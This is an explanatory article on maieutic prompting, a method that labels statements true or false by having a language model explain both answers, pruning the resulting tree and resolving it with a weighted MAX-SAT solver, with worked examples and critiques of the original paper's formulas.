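# Maieutic prompting: testing statements with a model's own explanations, and how far it carries over from common sense to facts

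## The task, and why the method was built for common sense

Maieutic prompting is a technique for deciding whether a statement is true using a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The model writes reasons why the statement would be true and reasons why it would be false. Those reasons go back into the model as new statements that also need verdicts, and optimisation software then picks the set of verdicts that leaves the least contradiction among the statements. Jung, Qin and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Maieutic Prompting*, a paper for the language-processing conference EMNLP, and tested it on statements that mostly require everyday knowledge. It is less clear how well the technique carries over to scientific and encyclopedic facts, and it did poorly in a later comparison on such material.

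### True or false, and how to score it

The task is to label a single sentence, such as "War cannot have a tie", True or False. (This one is False, since some wars end without a winner.) When the sentences are claims about specific facts, the task is called factuality checking. When a language model wrote the sentences, it is called hallucination detection, because a fluent falsehood in a model's output is usually called a "hallucination".

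Accuracy is the share of statements that get the right label. It misleads when false statements are rare. If 15 statements in 100 are false, a program that always answers True scores 85% without catching any of them. Precision is the share of statements flagged as false that are false, and recall is the share of all false statements that the method flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are fairly high. AUROC doesn't need a cut-off between "flagged" and "not flagged". It is the chance that a randomly chosen false statement ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, so blind guessing gives 0.5. It requires a graded score for each statement, because a true-or-false verdict gives too little to rank by. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree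 Propagation*, report accuracy, F1 and AUROC, but not separate precision and recall. They treat accuracy only as a reference point on the datasets where one label dominates.

### Getting a verdict out of a model

In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the model only an instruction and the statement. In few-shot prompting, the user first gives some example statements with their correct labels, then adds the new statement for the model to label in the same way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, allowed as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. The examples do not change the model's parameters, so *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes few-shot prompting as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training.

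There is no need to interpret a written reply. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so it is enough to compare two of them. Hou and colleagues prompt with "True or False?" and the statement, take the model's scores for "True" and "False" as the next word, and normalise them so that the two add up to one. If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the result is 0.75 for True. This number is the model's prior confidence in the statement, "prior" because no explanation has entered yet. Jung and colleagues write the corresponding verdict, under the name of standard prompting, as

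Â = argmax p(A | Q, C), where A is True or False.

Q is the statement, C the set of solved examples, and Â whichever answer has the higher probability.

On everyday statements, direct questioning of GPT-3 did little better than a coin. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, got 53.8% accuracy from it on CommonsenseQA 2.0, a collection of commonsense statements to label true or false. Hence the interest in explanation-based prompting, where the model first writes an explanation E and then answers with that explanation in view:

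E ~ p(E | Q, C), then Â = argmax p(A | Q, E, C).

In principle, the second step should average over every explanation the model could have written, weighting each by its probability. Nobody can list them all, so researchers sample one or a few.

The best-known version is chain-of-thought prompting, from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their solved examples include the intermediate steps as well as the answer. For the question of whether a pear would sink in water, the example says that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so the pear would float, and then answers no. The method helped only with models of around 100 billion parameters, and it helped most on problems with several steps. When the researchers read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers to school arithmetic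 problems, they found it sound in all but two. Arithmetic answers are rarely right by luck, but a random guess between two possible answers is right half the time, so a correct label is much weaker evidence that the explanation before it was sound.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) added a vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* they sampled 40 chains of thought for the same question, ignored what the chains contained, and took the most frequent final answer. The idea is that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. With one version of GPT-3, the vote raised accuracy from 60.1% to 78.0% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions like the one about the pear. The gain on StrategyQA may have been smaller for several reasons, including the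 higher starting point. Another could be that a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it.

Liu and colleagues' generated knowledge prompting separates the knowledge from the reasoning. GPT-3 first sees five human-written demonstrations, then writes up to 20 sentences of background for a question. One demonstration pairs a gap-fill item about how many wings penguins have with the knowledge that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a kind of bird. A second model then answers the question once with each background sentence in front of it, and the most confident answer is kept. For the statement "Part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others", the second model put nearly all its probability on yes without any background. When the generated sentence "The player with the lowest score wins" was added, nearly all of it moved to no. The procedure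 works well when the background sentence is true, but it has no step that checks whether it is.

### Three faults in a hundred answers

Maieutic prompting starts from that gap. Jung and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 100 questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0. They prompted it with examples that give an explanation and then an answer, and inspected the output by hand.

In 41% of cases, the explanation did not support the answer. Given "Smoke is not the source of fire", the model wrote that smoke is a result of fire, which supports the statement, but concluded that the statement was false. In 33%, the model gave the same label to a statement and its negation. For example, it answered True both when told that one is a number that comes before zero and when told that one is a number that comes after zero. In 35%, the model rejected its own explanation when given it as a question.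 It labelled "Butterflies fly with 3 wings" false, explaining that butterflies have four. Given "Butterflies have 4 wings", it also answered False, explaining that butterflies have two wings on each side of the body.

The percentages add up to 109, so some cases must have shown more than one fault. The butterfly answer is probably one of them, since two wings on each side makes four and the explanation therefore supports the statement the model then rejected. The inspection is weak evidence about language models in general, because it covers one model, now several generations old, and a hundred questions from a dataset whose items people wrote to mislead a model. The rates are therefore a poor guide to performance on easier questions and a worse one to current systems. For designing a method, the exact rates matter much less than the fact that a program can detect two of these faults without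 knowing the right answer. It can ask the model about both the statement and its negation and check whether the label flips, and it can give the model back its own explanation and check whether the model still labels it true.

A majority vote uses none of this information. Jung and colleagues doubt that voting can filter out only the incorrect explanations, because it counts final answers without examining the explanations. They instead collect explanations for both answers, including bad ones, arrange them in a tree and look for the most consistent combination of verdicts. A natural language inference (NLI) model, usually much smaller than the language model, does part of this work. It takes two sentences and classifies whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "Butterflies have 4 wings" contradicts "Butterflies fly with 3 wings", and "Butterflies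 are insects" is neutral towards both. The label describes only the relation between the two sentences, so an NLI model can correctly label two false sentences as contradictory.

### The midwife

"Maieutic" comes from the Greek for midwifery. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (quoted here in Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation), Socrates tells a young mathematician that he practises his mother's art of midwifery on minds instead of bodies. He says he is "sterile in point of wisdom" and produces no doctrine of his own, but can test whether another person's thought is "a mere image, an imposture, or a real and genuine offspring". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* stresses that Socrates can only tell whether an answer is fit to carry the inquiry further, and that he does this without already knowing the truth.

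Jung and colleagues follow the classicist Gregory Vlastos, who held that the maieutic method draws out what is implicit in the other person's beliefs and eliminates hypotheses that lead to contradictions. In their version, the language model is in labour, and the prompts and the solver act as midwife. The comparison fits rather well, partly because a midwife delivers only what is already there, a point the paper does not dwell on. It fails at the end of the dialogue, when Socrates has refuted all three of Theaetetus's definitions of knowledge and they part without an answer, an outcome that a true/false task does not allow.

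### What the authors claimed, and what others have said of them

Jung and colleagues describe the goal of their method a little more broadly than verifying common sense. They define it as inferring whether a statement "makes sense", and in the same sentence equate this with inferring its truth value. In the abstract, they say their benchmarks require complex commonsense reasoning, but in the body of the paper they call the same three benchmarks "commonsense reasoning and fact verification". One of them, CREAK, combines common sense with what they call accurate fact retrieval, and includes statements about particular people and characters, such as one about whether Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick. The narrower description, that the method was originally designed to verify commonsense statements, comes from Hou and colleagues, who gave it two years later when explaining the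 method's weak results on other material.

Still, the description is fair. Two of the three benchmarks consist of commonsense questions, and the acknowledgements in *Maieutic Prompting* list Machine Common Sense, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, among the funding sources. The stated goal also fits everyday statements better than others. For "War cannot have a tie", making sense and being true are nearly the same, whereas a biography can make perfect sense and still give the wrong year of birth.

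The remaining reasons are inferred from how the method works. It consults no outside source. The language model generates every explanation and judges how credible each one is, and the NLI model adds only relations between sentences. The method therefore has to assume that the relevant knowledge is already in the language model and that the difficulty is getting it out consistently. For common sense, that was a reasonable assumption in 2022, and some of the evidence came from Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on maieutic prompting. On the development questions of CommonsenseQA 2.0, a fine-tuned model scored 69.9% unaided, 72.4% with sentences generated by GPT-3 and 74.0% with snippets from a Google search. On the test questions, the gap between generated sentences and Google shrank to 0.3 points, so looking things up added very little.

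Their results differ on QASC, a set of multiple-choice questions in grade-school science. A fine-tuned model scored 81.8% unaided, 84.0% with generated knowledge, and 90.1% with retrieved facts. The comparison overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the retrieved sentences were the facts from which the question-writers had built each question. But it still suggests that GPT-3 often failed to supply the fact needed to answer a science question.

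### Commonsense statements and factual claims

Definitions of common sense tend to rest on who has the knowledge. The DARPA programme defines it as a basic ability, shared by nearly all people, to perceive, understand and judge things (quoted in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, 2020). In their chapter of *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), Jing Zhang and Haoyang Li add that it differs in form from encyclopedic knowledge, which usually fits a triplet of two entities and a relation (a city, "capital of", a country). Common sense is often implicit and hard to write down that way. Davis writes in a survey, quoted in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), that commonsense knowledge "is not book learning, explicitly taught in schools".

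The border between commonsense statements and factual claims is blurry. The same comparison of definitions lists "London is in the south of England" among John McCarthy's examples of common sense, although the sentence is easily written as a triplet. The number of wings on a butterfly is a quantity that many adults would have to think about, yet the item comes from a commonsense dataset. A workable distinction is that a person can judge a commonsense statement from everyday knowledge, while the truth of a factual claim depends on a specific scientific or encyclopedic fact, such as a date, a quantity or a mechanism.

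Explanations are easier to judge for common-sense claims than for factual ones. Asked why "War cannot have a tie" would be true, GPT-3 wrote that a war always has a victor and a loser; asked why it would be false, it wrote that the loser is not always clear. Any adult can weigh these explanations against each other. Hou and colleagues use a claim about the freezing point of water on Mount Everest, and judging it requires knowing that low air pressure hardly changes that point. A reader who does not know this will find nothing wrong with the false explanation "Water freezes at a much lower temperature up there because the air is thin."

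## How the tree of explanations is grown

After the language model has written explanations for both answers, a simple test identifies the ones it gives inconsistent answers about, and the model then explains those too. Jung and colleagues call the resulting structure a maieutic tree. The statement to be checked is the root, each explanation is a node attached to the sentence it explains, and a node with nothing below it is a leaf.

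### Reasons for both answers

To start the tree for "War cannot have a tie", the program sends GPT-3 the solved examples followed by "War cannot have a tie? True, because" and lets the model finish the sentence. One completion was "In a context of war, there's always a victor and a loser." The program also sends the statement with "False, because" at the end, and GPT-3 replied, among other things, that many past wars had no declared victor. *Maieutic Prompting* writes this step as

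abductive(Q) = (E_T, E_F), where E_A ~ p(E | Q, A, C).

E_T is the explanation for True and E_F the explanation for False. Unlike in chain-of-thought prompting, the explanation also depends on the answer A, which the program fixes before the model writes the explanation. The term "abductive" comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it for reasoning backwards from an observation to something that would explain it. It fits only loosely here, because one of the two answers being explained is always wrong.

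*Maieutic Prompting* gives two reasons for fixing the answer first. The first is that a model that explains before it answers has to write something that is on topic and also helps to choose between the answers. Fixing the answer removes the second requirement, and asking for both sides often produces an explanation that the model would not otherwise have written. This seems plausible in the war example, where one of GPT-3's reasons for False was that the Korean War ended in an armistice and therefore in a draw. A model that leans towards "every war has a loser" is unlikely to mention Korea unless a prompt makes it argue the other side. The second reason is that the label makes explanations more specific. Language models tend to write bland sentences that would suit any answer, and the opening "False, because" makes such sentences less likely.

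Neither reason implies that the explanations are true. In half of the first prompts, the model has to defend the wrong answer. A completion also does not always support the answer it was meant to. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 had to explain why it is false that someone who travels far enough west from the west coast will reach the east coast. One of its explanations was that a long enough journey in any direction leads to the opposite coast, which supports the claim.

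Some completions only restate the answer they are meant to explain. *Maieutic Prompting* gives an example in which the prompt asked why it was false that the Earth consists mainly of air and helium, and GPT-3 wrote "The earth is not made primarily of air and helium." Testing such a sentence only repeats the original question in other words. GPT-3 answered inconsistently about this denial, so the program asked for further reasons and got a real one, that air and helium are only part of the atmosphere. If GPT-3 had answered consistently, the program would have kept the denial in the tree as a finished reason.

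### Asking about an explanation and its negation

Each explanation goes back to the model as a statement to be labelled True or False, and so does its negation. A proposition has logical integrity, or is "logically integral", if the model gives the two opposite labels. With ¬E for the negation of E, the definition is:

integral(E) = 1 if argmax p(A | E, C) = True and argmax p(A | ¬E, C) = False,

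or if argmax p(A | E, C) = False and argmax p(A | ¬E, C) = True.

Otherwise integral(E) = 0.

The authors label the first case "integral / True" and the second "integral / False". An explanation can therefore pass because the model consistently rejects it, even though the same model wrote it. It fails only when the model gives the same answer to the explanation and to its negation. Co-author Welleck's talk slides, *Maeutic Prompting* (2022), illustrate such a failure with the war example, in which the model answers True to both "Wars always have a victor and a loser" and "Wars do not always have a victor and a loser".

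The paper's test doesn't use the original statement, so an explanation can pass while having nothing to do with the statement it is supposed to explain. A prompting guide in OpenAI's cookbook, a public collection of examples, describes the test differently in a revision that Sanders merged. In the guide's version, the prompt contains both the question and the explanation, and the explanation passes if reversing it reverses the answer. That version would measure whether the explanation matters to the question.

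A footnote in *Maieutic Prompting* gives two ways to form the negation. The program can add a prefix such as "It is wrong to say that" to the sentence, or it can ask the language model to write the negation. Adding a prefix is mechanical and always denies the whole sentence, but it produces clumsy wording. A model that reacts mainly to the familiar words after the prefix will give the same answer to the sentence and its negation, and the explanation will fail because of the wording.

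A model-written negation reads more naturally but may be wrong. The negation of "Wars always have a victor and a loser" is "Wars do not always have a victor and a loser". "Wars never have a victor and a loser" is not its negation, because both it and the original are false, since some wars have a clear loser and others do not. A model that correctly rejected both would fail the test. Sentences with several parts are harder to negate. The explanation about Korea says that the war ended in an armistice, that it was therefore a draw, and that neither side could claim victory. Its negation is true if any one of these is wrong, but a model asked for a negation may well deny only the last part.

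The test also does not account for how sure the model is, because argmax keeps only the more probable label. Suppose the model gives True a probability of 0.51 for an explanation and 0.49 for its negation. The explanation passes, although the two probabilities are nearly equal. With 0.95 and 0.55 it fails because both are above one half, even though the gap between them is much larger. A model biased towards True will produce many failures of this kind. The probabilities themselves are used only at the later stage, as weights for the solver.

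### Which branches grow and which are cut

A branch ends when an explanation passes the test. If an explanation fails, the program treats it as a new statement and prompts the model to explain why it would be true and why it would be false. The new explanations go through the same test, up to a maximum depth. The method is meant to find propositions that the model judges consistently, so there is no reason to extend a branch once it has found one.

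Once the tree reaches its maximum depth, the program removes every leaf that failed. It then works upwards, removing any failed explanation with nothing left below it. A failed explanation stays if a passing one remains below it, so the finished tree can contain propositions on which the model contradicts itself, but all of its leaves have passed.

*Maieutic Prompting* shows the finished tree for the war example, with the following contents in slightly shortened form.

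| Explanation | Written as a reason why | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| One side can win a war only if the other loses | the statement is true | Passes as True |
| In a war there is always a victor and a loser | the statement is true | Fails, so the model explains it in turn |
| In any conflict there is a winner and a loser | there is always a victor and a loser | Passes as False |
| Both sides may claim victory, or the loser may be unclear | there is not always a victor and a loser | Passes as True |
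| Many past wars had no declared victor | the statement is false | Passes as True |
| The Korean War ended in an armistice, so in a draw | the statement is false | Passes as True |

The second explanation shows why the tree is grown recursively: when the model's answers about an explanation are inconsistent, further explanations can provide related propositions that it judges consistently. GPT-3 gave inconsistent answers on whether a war always has a victor and a loser, but consistent answers on the two reasons it then generated. It judged the broader claim about all conflicts false and the claim that the loser may be unclear true. Both judgments count against the second explanation.

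The travel example shows a weakness of pruning, which cannot tell whether an explanation supports the answer it was generated for. One explanation for False was "You cannot reach the east coast by going west." It failed the test, so the program prompted GPT-3 to explain why that sentence would be true. GPT-3 wrote that a traveller can reach the east coast by going west around the world. This contradicts the sentence it was supposed to explain, but it passed the test and stayed. When prompted to explain why the sentence would be false, GPT-3 wrote that someone who keeps to a particular straight line eventually gets to the other side. This is a sensible reason, but the program pruned it because the model was inconsistent about it. The paper uses the example to illustrate pruning and doesn't comment on the mismatch. The mismatch does little harm here, since the surviving sentence is true and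 a later step compares the sentences with each other.

### Eighteen explanations and what they cost

In the experiments, Jung and colleagues set the maximum depth to 2. At the first level, GPT-3 writes three explanations for True and three for False using nucleus sampling, which draws each next word at random from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. The May 2022 version of *Maieutic Prompting* gives p as 0.7, and the October revision gives 1.0, which excludes no words. At the second level, the model writes one explanation per side for each failed explanation, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Sampling makes the six first-level explanations differ, and greedy decoding makes errors at the second level a little less likely.

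If all six first-level explanations fail, each gets two explanations of its own, and the tree then has 6 + 12 = 18 nodes, not counting the statement. With w explanations per side at the first level and one per side afterwards, a tree of depth D has at most 2w(2^D − 1) nodes. For w = 3, that is 42 at depth 3 and 90 at depth 4. Three per side at every level would give 42 nodes at depth 2 and 258 at depth 3, which explains why the method stops early wherever possible.

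Each explanation requires one generation and two truth queries, one for the sentence and one for its negation. Testing a single statement therefore takes at most 18 generations and 36 truth queries, or 54 calls to the language model, compared with one call for a direct question. If the model also writes the negations, the maximum rises to 72. Most trees should need fewer calls. If f of the first six explanations fail, the program makes 6 + 2f generations and 12 + 4f truth queries, so a statement whose six explanations all pass needs 18 calls.

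The war tree probably fell in between. The numbering of its explanations skips one of the three for True and one of the three for False, presumably because the program pruned them. If so, three of the six first-level explanations failed, GPT-3 wrote six more, and only two of those stayed in the tree. GPT-3 would then have written 12 explanations and answered 24 truth queries to produce a tree of six nodes.

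A truth query takes less computation than a generation because it needs only the probabilities of two possible next words, not a whole sentence, although every call has to include the six solved examples. The program later reuses the probabilities from the truth queries as belief weights. In the paper's comparisons, self-consistency and generated knowledge prompting each sampled 20 explanations per question, slightly more than the largest possible maieutic tree contains. Maieutic prompting therefore generates no more text than these two methods, and its additional computation is mainly the truth queries. It also has to run in stages, because the program must test the first level of the tree before starting the second, whereas it can sample all 20 chains for a majority vote at the same time.

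Accuracy stopped improving when the tree grew beyond depth 2 and three explanations per side. The paper attributes this to explanations that repeat each other as the tree gets wider and drift from the topic as it gets deeper. They drift because a second-level prompt contains the explanation above it but not the original statement.

The tree for "A city will always have transient traffic" shows how quickly this can happen. One first-level explanation, that a city is a place where many people come and go, failed the test. GPT-3 was then asked why that explanation would be true, and wrote that a city is a place where many people live. When asked why it would be false, it wrote that a city is a place where people live and work. These sentences are supposed to support opposite answers, but they mean almost the same thing, and neither mentions traffic. Both passed the test and remained in the tree.

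### A contradiction in the paper's own algorithm

The appendix of *Maieutic Prompting* gives pseudocode for generating the tree (Algorithm 1), but a central line of it contradicts the rest of the paper. In the main text, the program expands explanations that fail the integrity test and stops at those that pass. Algorithm 1 expands a node E when integral(E) = 1, which means the program would expand the explanations that pass instead.

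The two rules produce different trees. Under the printed algorithm, the explanation that a war always has a victor and a loser would fail, receive no explanations of its own and be pruned. GPT-3 would therefore never generate the remark about unclear losers. It would instead have to justify sentences it already judged consistently, such as the one about Korea. No self-contradictory proposition could remain in the tree, so the method could no longer resolve doubtful explanations by looking at the reasons behind them.

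The pseudocode is almost certainly a mistake. The paper's worked examples follow the main text. In the travel example, the passing explanation ends its branch and the failing one gets two more explanations. Welleck's slides give the rule as "Expand if not logically integral" and "Stop if logically integral". The guide that Sanders merged gives the same rule, although its author may have just followed the paper's text.

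Changing the 1 to a 0 does not fully fix the algorithm, because the loop also applies the condition to the original statement. As printed, the algorithm would generate no explanations for a statement on which the model contradicts itself, and with the 0 it would generate none for a statement on which the model is consistent. In the main text, the program always explains the original statement, whether or not the model is consistent on it, and tests only the explanations. To match the main text, an implementation should therefore expand the root unconditionally and apply the corrected condition only to the nodes below it.

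### A stable answer can be wrong

Jung and colleagues argue that the truth values of integral propositions are more credible because the model gives each proposition and its negation opposite labels. There is a good argument for this, within limits, since exactly one of a proposition and its negation is true. If the model gives both the same label, it has certainly made one mistake, whereas if it gives them opposite labels, it has made either none or two.

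How much this helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose it labels any sentence correctly with probability a, independently for a proposition and its negation. Among the propositions that pass, the share it labels correctly is

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²).

The share of passing propositions with the right label is 94% for a = 0.8 and 69% for a = 0.6, so passing the test is good evidence that a label is right. At a = 0.5 the share is 50%, and the test has no value. Below that the test does harm, and at a = 0.4 only 31% of the passing propositions have the right label. These figures also rest on the generous assumption that the model's errors on a sentence and its negation are independent. A model that has absorbed a misconception will tend to get both wrong together, and the proposition then passes the test with the wrong label.

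Explanations can also easily pass the test by luck. If the model chose its labels at random, with equal probability, half of all explanations would pass. An explanation that failed would have two more chances at the second level, so a branch would survive with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8. Pruning by itself therefore removes little of what a model produces when it is guessing. GPT-3's labels are not random, however, and more branches would be cut for a model that strongly favoured True.

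One failure shown in *Maieutic Prompting* is consistent with this. The statement was "Everyone is capable of moving lower in the food chain", which the dataset marks as false. The finished tree contains four explanations, two for each answer, and all four passed as True. The two for False both mention people who cannot digest complex proteins, but one concludes that such people must eat from lower in the food chain and the other that they must eat from higher up. GPT-3 consistently judged both True, so the program did not ask for reasons behind either, and the method answered True.

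The stopping rule makes such errors hard to correct, because the program asks for further reasons only where the model is unsure. For example, a model might judge the false explanation about thin air and the freezing point on Mount Everest to be true and its negation false. The explanation would then pass the test, and the branch would end before the model was asked how air pressure affects the freezing point. A model that only half-remembered the physics and contradicted itself would have to explain further, and might still reach the right answer.

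## How the tree is turned into a verdict

A finished tree usually holds reasons for both answers, and the model may accept some from each side. In the war example, GPT-3 accepted one reason why a war cannot have a tie and two reasons why it can. To get a single verdict, the program gives each judgment and each link between sentences a number. A solver then looks for the set of true and false labels for the sentences that gives the highest total, counting only the judgments and links that the labels satisfy.

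### Two weights

*Maieutic Prompting* introduces its belief and consistency weights with the statement "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars". The language model continues "False, because" with "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". Jung and colleagues infer that the model treats the sentence about Star Trek as true, which the belief weight measures, and that it treats this sentence as a reason to reject the statement, which the consistency weight measures.

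For an explanation E with negation ¬E, the belief weight is

w_E = [p(True | E, C) − p(True | ¬E, C)] / [p(True | E, C) + p(True | ¬E, C)],

where C is again the set of solved examples. If the model gives True a probability of 0.90 for the Star Trek sentence and 0.10 for its negation, the weight is 0.80. Equal probabilities give 0.

Welleck's slides first show a simpler version, p(True | E, C) alone, then the full formula. The subtraction matters when a model leans towards True. If the model gives a sentence a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.45, the simple version gives 0.95 and the full formula 0.36. The full formula also reflects the model's confidence, which the integrity test does not. An explanation that passes with 0.51 against 0.49 gets a weight of 0.02 and hardly affects the verdict.

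Only the leaves of the tree get a belief constraint, because the model contradicts itself about every explanation higher up. The statement at the root gets none either, so the model's prior confidence in it does not affect the verdict, even when that confidence is close to 1.

The consistency weight rests on the idea that a consistent model should find a reason for False more probable after "False, because" than after "True, because". If the model wrote E for the answer A to the statement Q, and ¬A is the other answer, then

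w_{E,Q,A} = p(E | Q, A, C) / [p(E | Q, A, C) + p(E | Q, ¬A, C)].

At the second level of the tree, the explanation above E takes the place of Q. The consistency weight lies between 0 and 1. A sentence that is equally probable under both answers gets 0.5, so it still pushes the verdict towards the answer the model wrote it for. The belief weight, by contrast, drops to zero when it carries no information.

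The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences multiply. If every word is 10% more probable under one answer than under the other, an explanation of ten words gets a consistency weight of 0.72 and one of twenty words gets 0.87, even though the longer one may not be the better reason.

*Language Models with Rationality* (2023), which presents a related system called REFLEX, raises the more basic objection that maieutic prompting does not check its rules against the model. REFLEX asks the model directly whether one sentence implies another and scores the strength of the answer. The consistency weight in maieutic prompting instead infers the link from word probabilities, which depend on phrasing as well as logic. For example, a sentence containing "not" may well be more probable after "False, because", whatever it says about the statement.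 The objection seems right, but REFLEX's remedy relies on another answer from a model whose answers are already in doubt.

### From weights to constraints

Each leaf gives the solver one constraint about itself. The constraint is E if the explanation passed the integrity test as True, and ¬E if it passed as False. Each link in the tree gives a constraint about two sentences:

E → Q if the model wrote E as a reason for True,

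E → ¬Q if the model wrote E as a reason for False.

The arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second", so only a true first part with a false second part violates it. A false explanation therefore satisfies its link whether Q is judged true or false. Refuting a reason for Q removes support for Q but doesn't count as evidence against it.

The program then chooses truth values for the statement and all the explanations so as to maximise

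Σ_c w_c · 1[c is satisfied].

The sum runs over all constraints c, w_c is the weight of constraint c, and the bracketed term is 1 if the chosen truth values satisfy that constraint and 0 if they do not. This is the weighted MAX-SAT problem, in which a solver looks for the assignment of truth values that satisfies the greatest total weight of constraints. The plain satisfiability problem is to decide whether any assignment satisfies every constraint at once, and often none does when there are reasons on both sides.

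Each additional sentence doubles the number of possible assignments, which makes large MAX-SAT problems hard. But maieutic trees are small. The largest in the experiments had 18 explanations plus the statement, which gives 2^19 = 524,288 assignments, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Jung and colleagues used an off-the-shelf solver called RC2. Wrong verdicts therefore come from the sentences or the weights, and hardly ever from the search.

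In the war tree, the explanation that a war always has a victor and a loser has no belief constraint, so its truth value depends on its links. GPT-3 rejected the second-level reason supporting this explanation, so that reason has no effect. It accepted the opposing reason, that the loser may be unclear, and the link from that reason favours marking the explanation false. Once the solver does so, the explanation no longer supports the original statement.

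### A sign that points the wrong way

The printed formulas give the wrong result for explanations that the model rejects. Suppose the model assigns True a probability of 0.2 for an explanation E and 0.8 for its negation. The belief weight is then −0.6, and because E passed the test as False, its constraint is ¬E. Marking E false satisfies the constraint and adds −0.6 to the total, while marking E true adds nothing. Following the formulas literally therefore favors marking E true, even though the model rates it as false.

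One repair is to use the absolute value, which gives ¬E a weight of 0.6. Another is to keep the negative weight but attach it to E instead of ¬E. Either way, marking E false scores 0.6 higher than marking it true, which is presumably what Jung and colleagues intended.

Standard software would not catch the slip. *Boolean formula manipulation*, in the documentation for PySAT, a library that includes RC2, describes a function that replaces each negatively weighted constraint with its negation and makes the weight positive. The function correctly turns E with weight −0.6 into ¬E with weight 0.6, but it turns ¬E with weight −0.6, the combination in the printed formulas, into E with weight 0.6.

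### Captain Kirk with invented numbers

The weights in this example are invented, to show the arithmetic. The statement is "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars". The model's reason for False is "He is a character in Star Trek", with a belief weight of 0.80 and a consistency weight of 0.70. Its reason for True is "He appears in a space series", with 0.45 and 0.55. The second sentence is true but harmless, since it leaves open which series. Three sentences allow eight assignments:

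| Statement | Star Trek sentence | Space-series sentence | Satisfied weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.55 | 2.05 |
| False | True | True | 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.45 | 1.95 |
| False | False | False | 0.70 + 0.55 | 1.25 |
| False | False | True | 0.70 + 0.45 | 1.15 |
| True | True | True | 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.55 | 1.80 |
| True | False | True | 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.55 | 1.70 |
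| True | True | False | 0.80 + 0.55 | 1.35 |
| True | False | False | 0.70 + 0.55 | 1.25 |

The verdict of False, by 2.05 to 1.80, is correct, but the solver reaches it by marking a true sentence false. If the statement is false, marking the space-series sentence true breaks its link and loses 0.55, while marking it false loses only 0.45. Anyone who read the tree for the reasons behind the verdict would wrongly conclude that Captain Kirk does not appear in a space series.

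In a tree with a single level, the whole calculation comes down to a weighted vote. Each explanation appears in only two constraints, its belief and its link, so for a given verdict the solver can settle each explanation separately. An explanation that the model accepts costs nothing if the verdict agrees with it. If the verdict goes against it, the solver has to give up the smaller of its two weights. Write S(True) and S(False) for the best totals with the statement true and false, and v_E for the smaller of the two weights of an accepted explanation E. Then

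S(True) − S(False) = (sum of v_E over reasons for True) − (sum of v_E over reasons for False).

In the example this is 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25, the same as 1.80 − 2.05. Explanations that the model rejects don't count. Jung and colleagues present their method as an alternative to majority voting. It differs in that the votes have unequal weights and a second level can cancel some of them, but it is still closer to a vote than the term "logical constraints" suggests.

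This vote can go wrong when many weak reasons agree. Suppose the model adds another harmless reason for True, that Kirk commands a spaceship, with the same weights as the space-series sentence. The two harmless sentences now total 0.90, against 0.70 for the Star Trek sentence, and the verdict switches to True, by 2.80 to 2.60. Yet the new sentence does no more to connect Kirk to Star Wars than the space-series sentence did.

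An earlier system had already made the same kind of error. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used a weighted MAX-SAT solver to correct a language model's answers to simple questions about 85 animals and plants. Their 2,612 constraints, many gathered by hand from the knowledge base ConceptNet, included rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and solving for them raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. But the solver also reversed the correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because several weak hints, such as that rats catch mice and have tails, together outweighed a strong rule. A few months after maieutic prompting appeared, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced such rules with relations from an NLI model, in a system called ConCoRD. On questions from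 the BeliefBank dataset, this raised F1 from 83.1% to 91.4% for the smaller of their two models, compared with 86.2% when they used the dataset's own constraints. Both systems reconcile answers to questions that a user supplies and give weight to the model's direct answer to each, whereas maieutic prompting generates the related sentences itself and ignores the model's direct answer to the statement. A survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, places BeliefBank and ConCoRD under negation consistency and maieutic prompting under implication consistency, but all three methods end by solving the same kind of optimisation problem.

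### What the NLI verifier adds

The full version of maieutic prompting also uses an NLI model, which Jung and colleagues call the verifier. Its relations replace the links based on the consistency weight, while the belief constraints stay as they were. The verifier is RoBERTa, a language model that has had further training on MNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. The program gives it pairs of sentences from the tree, including the original statement, and translates the labels as follows:

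- if E₁ entails E₂, the constraint is E₁ → E₂;
- if E₁ contradicts E₂, the constraint is E₁ → ¬E₂;
- if E₁ is neutral towards E₂, there is no constraint.

Every constraint from the verifier has a weight of 1. The program checks each pair of sentences in both directions, because "Kirk is a character in Star Trek" entails "Kirk is a fictional character" but not the other way round. A full tree of 19 sentences therefore needs 19 × 18 = 342 comparisons, and the war tree, with seven sentences, needs 42.

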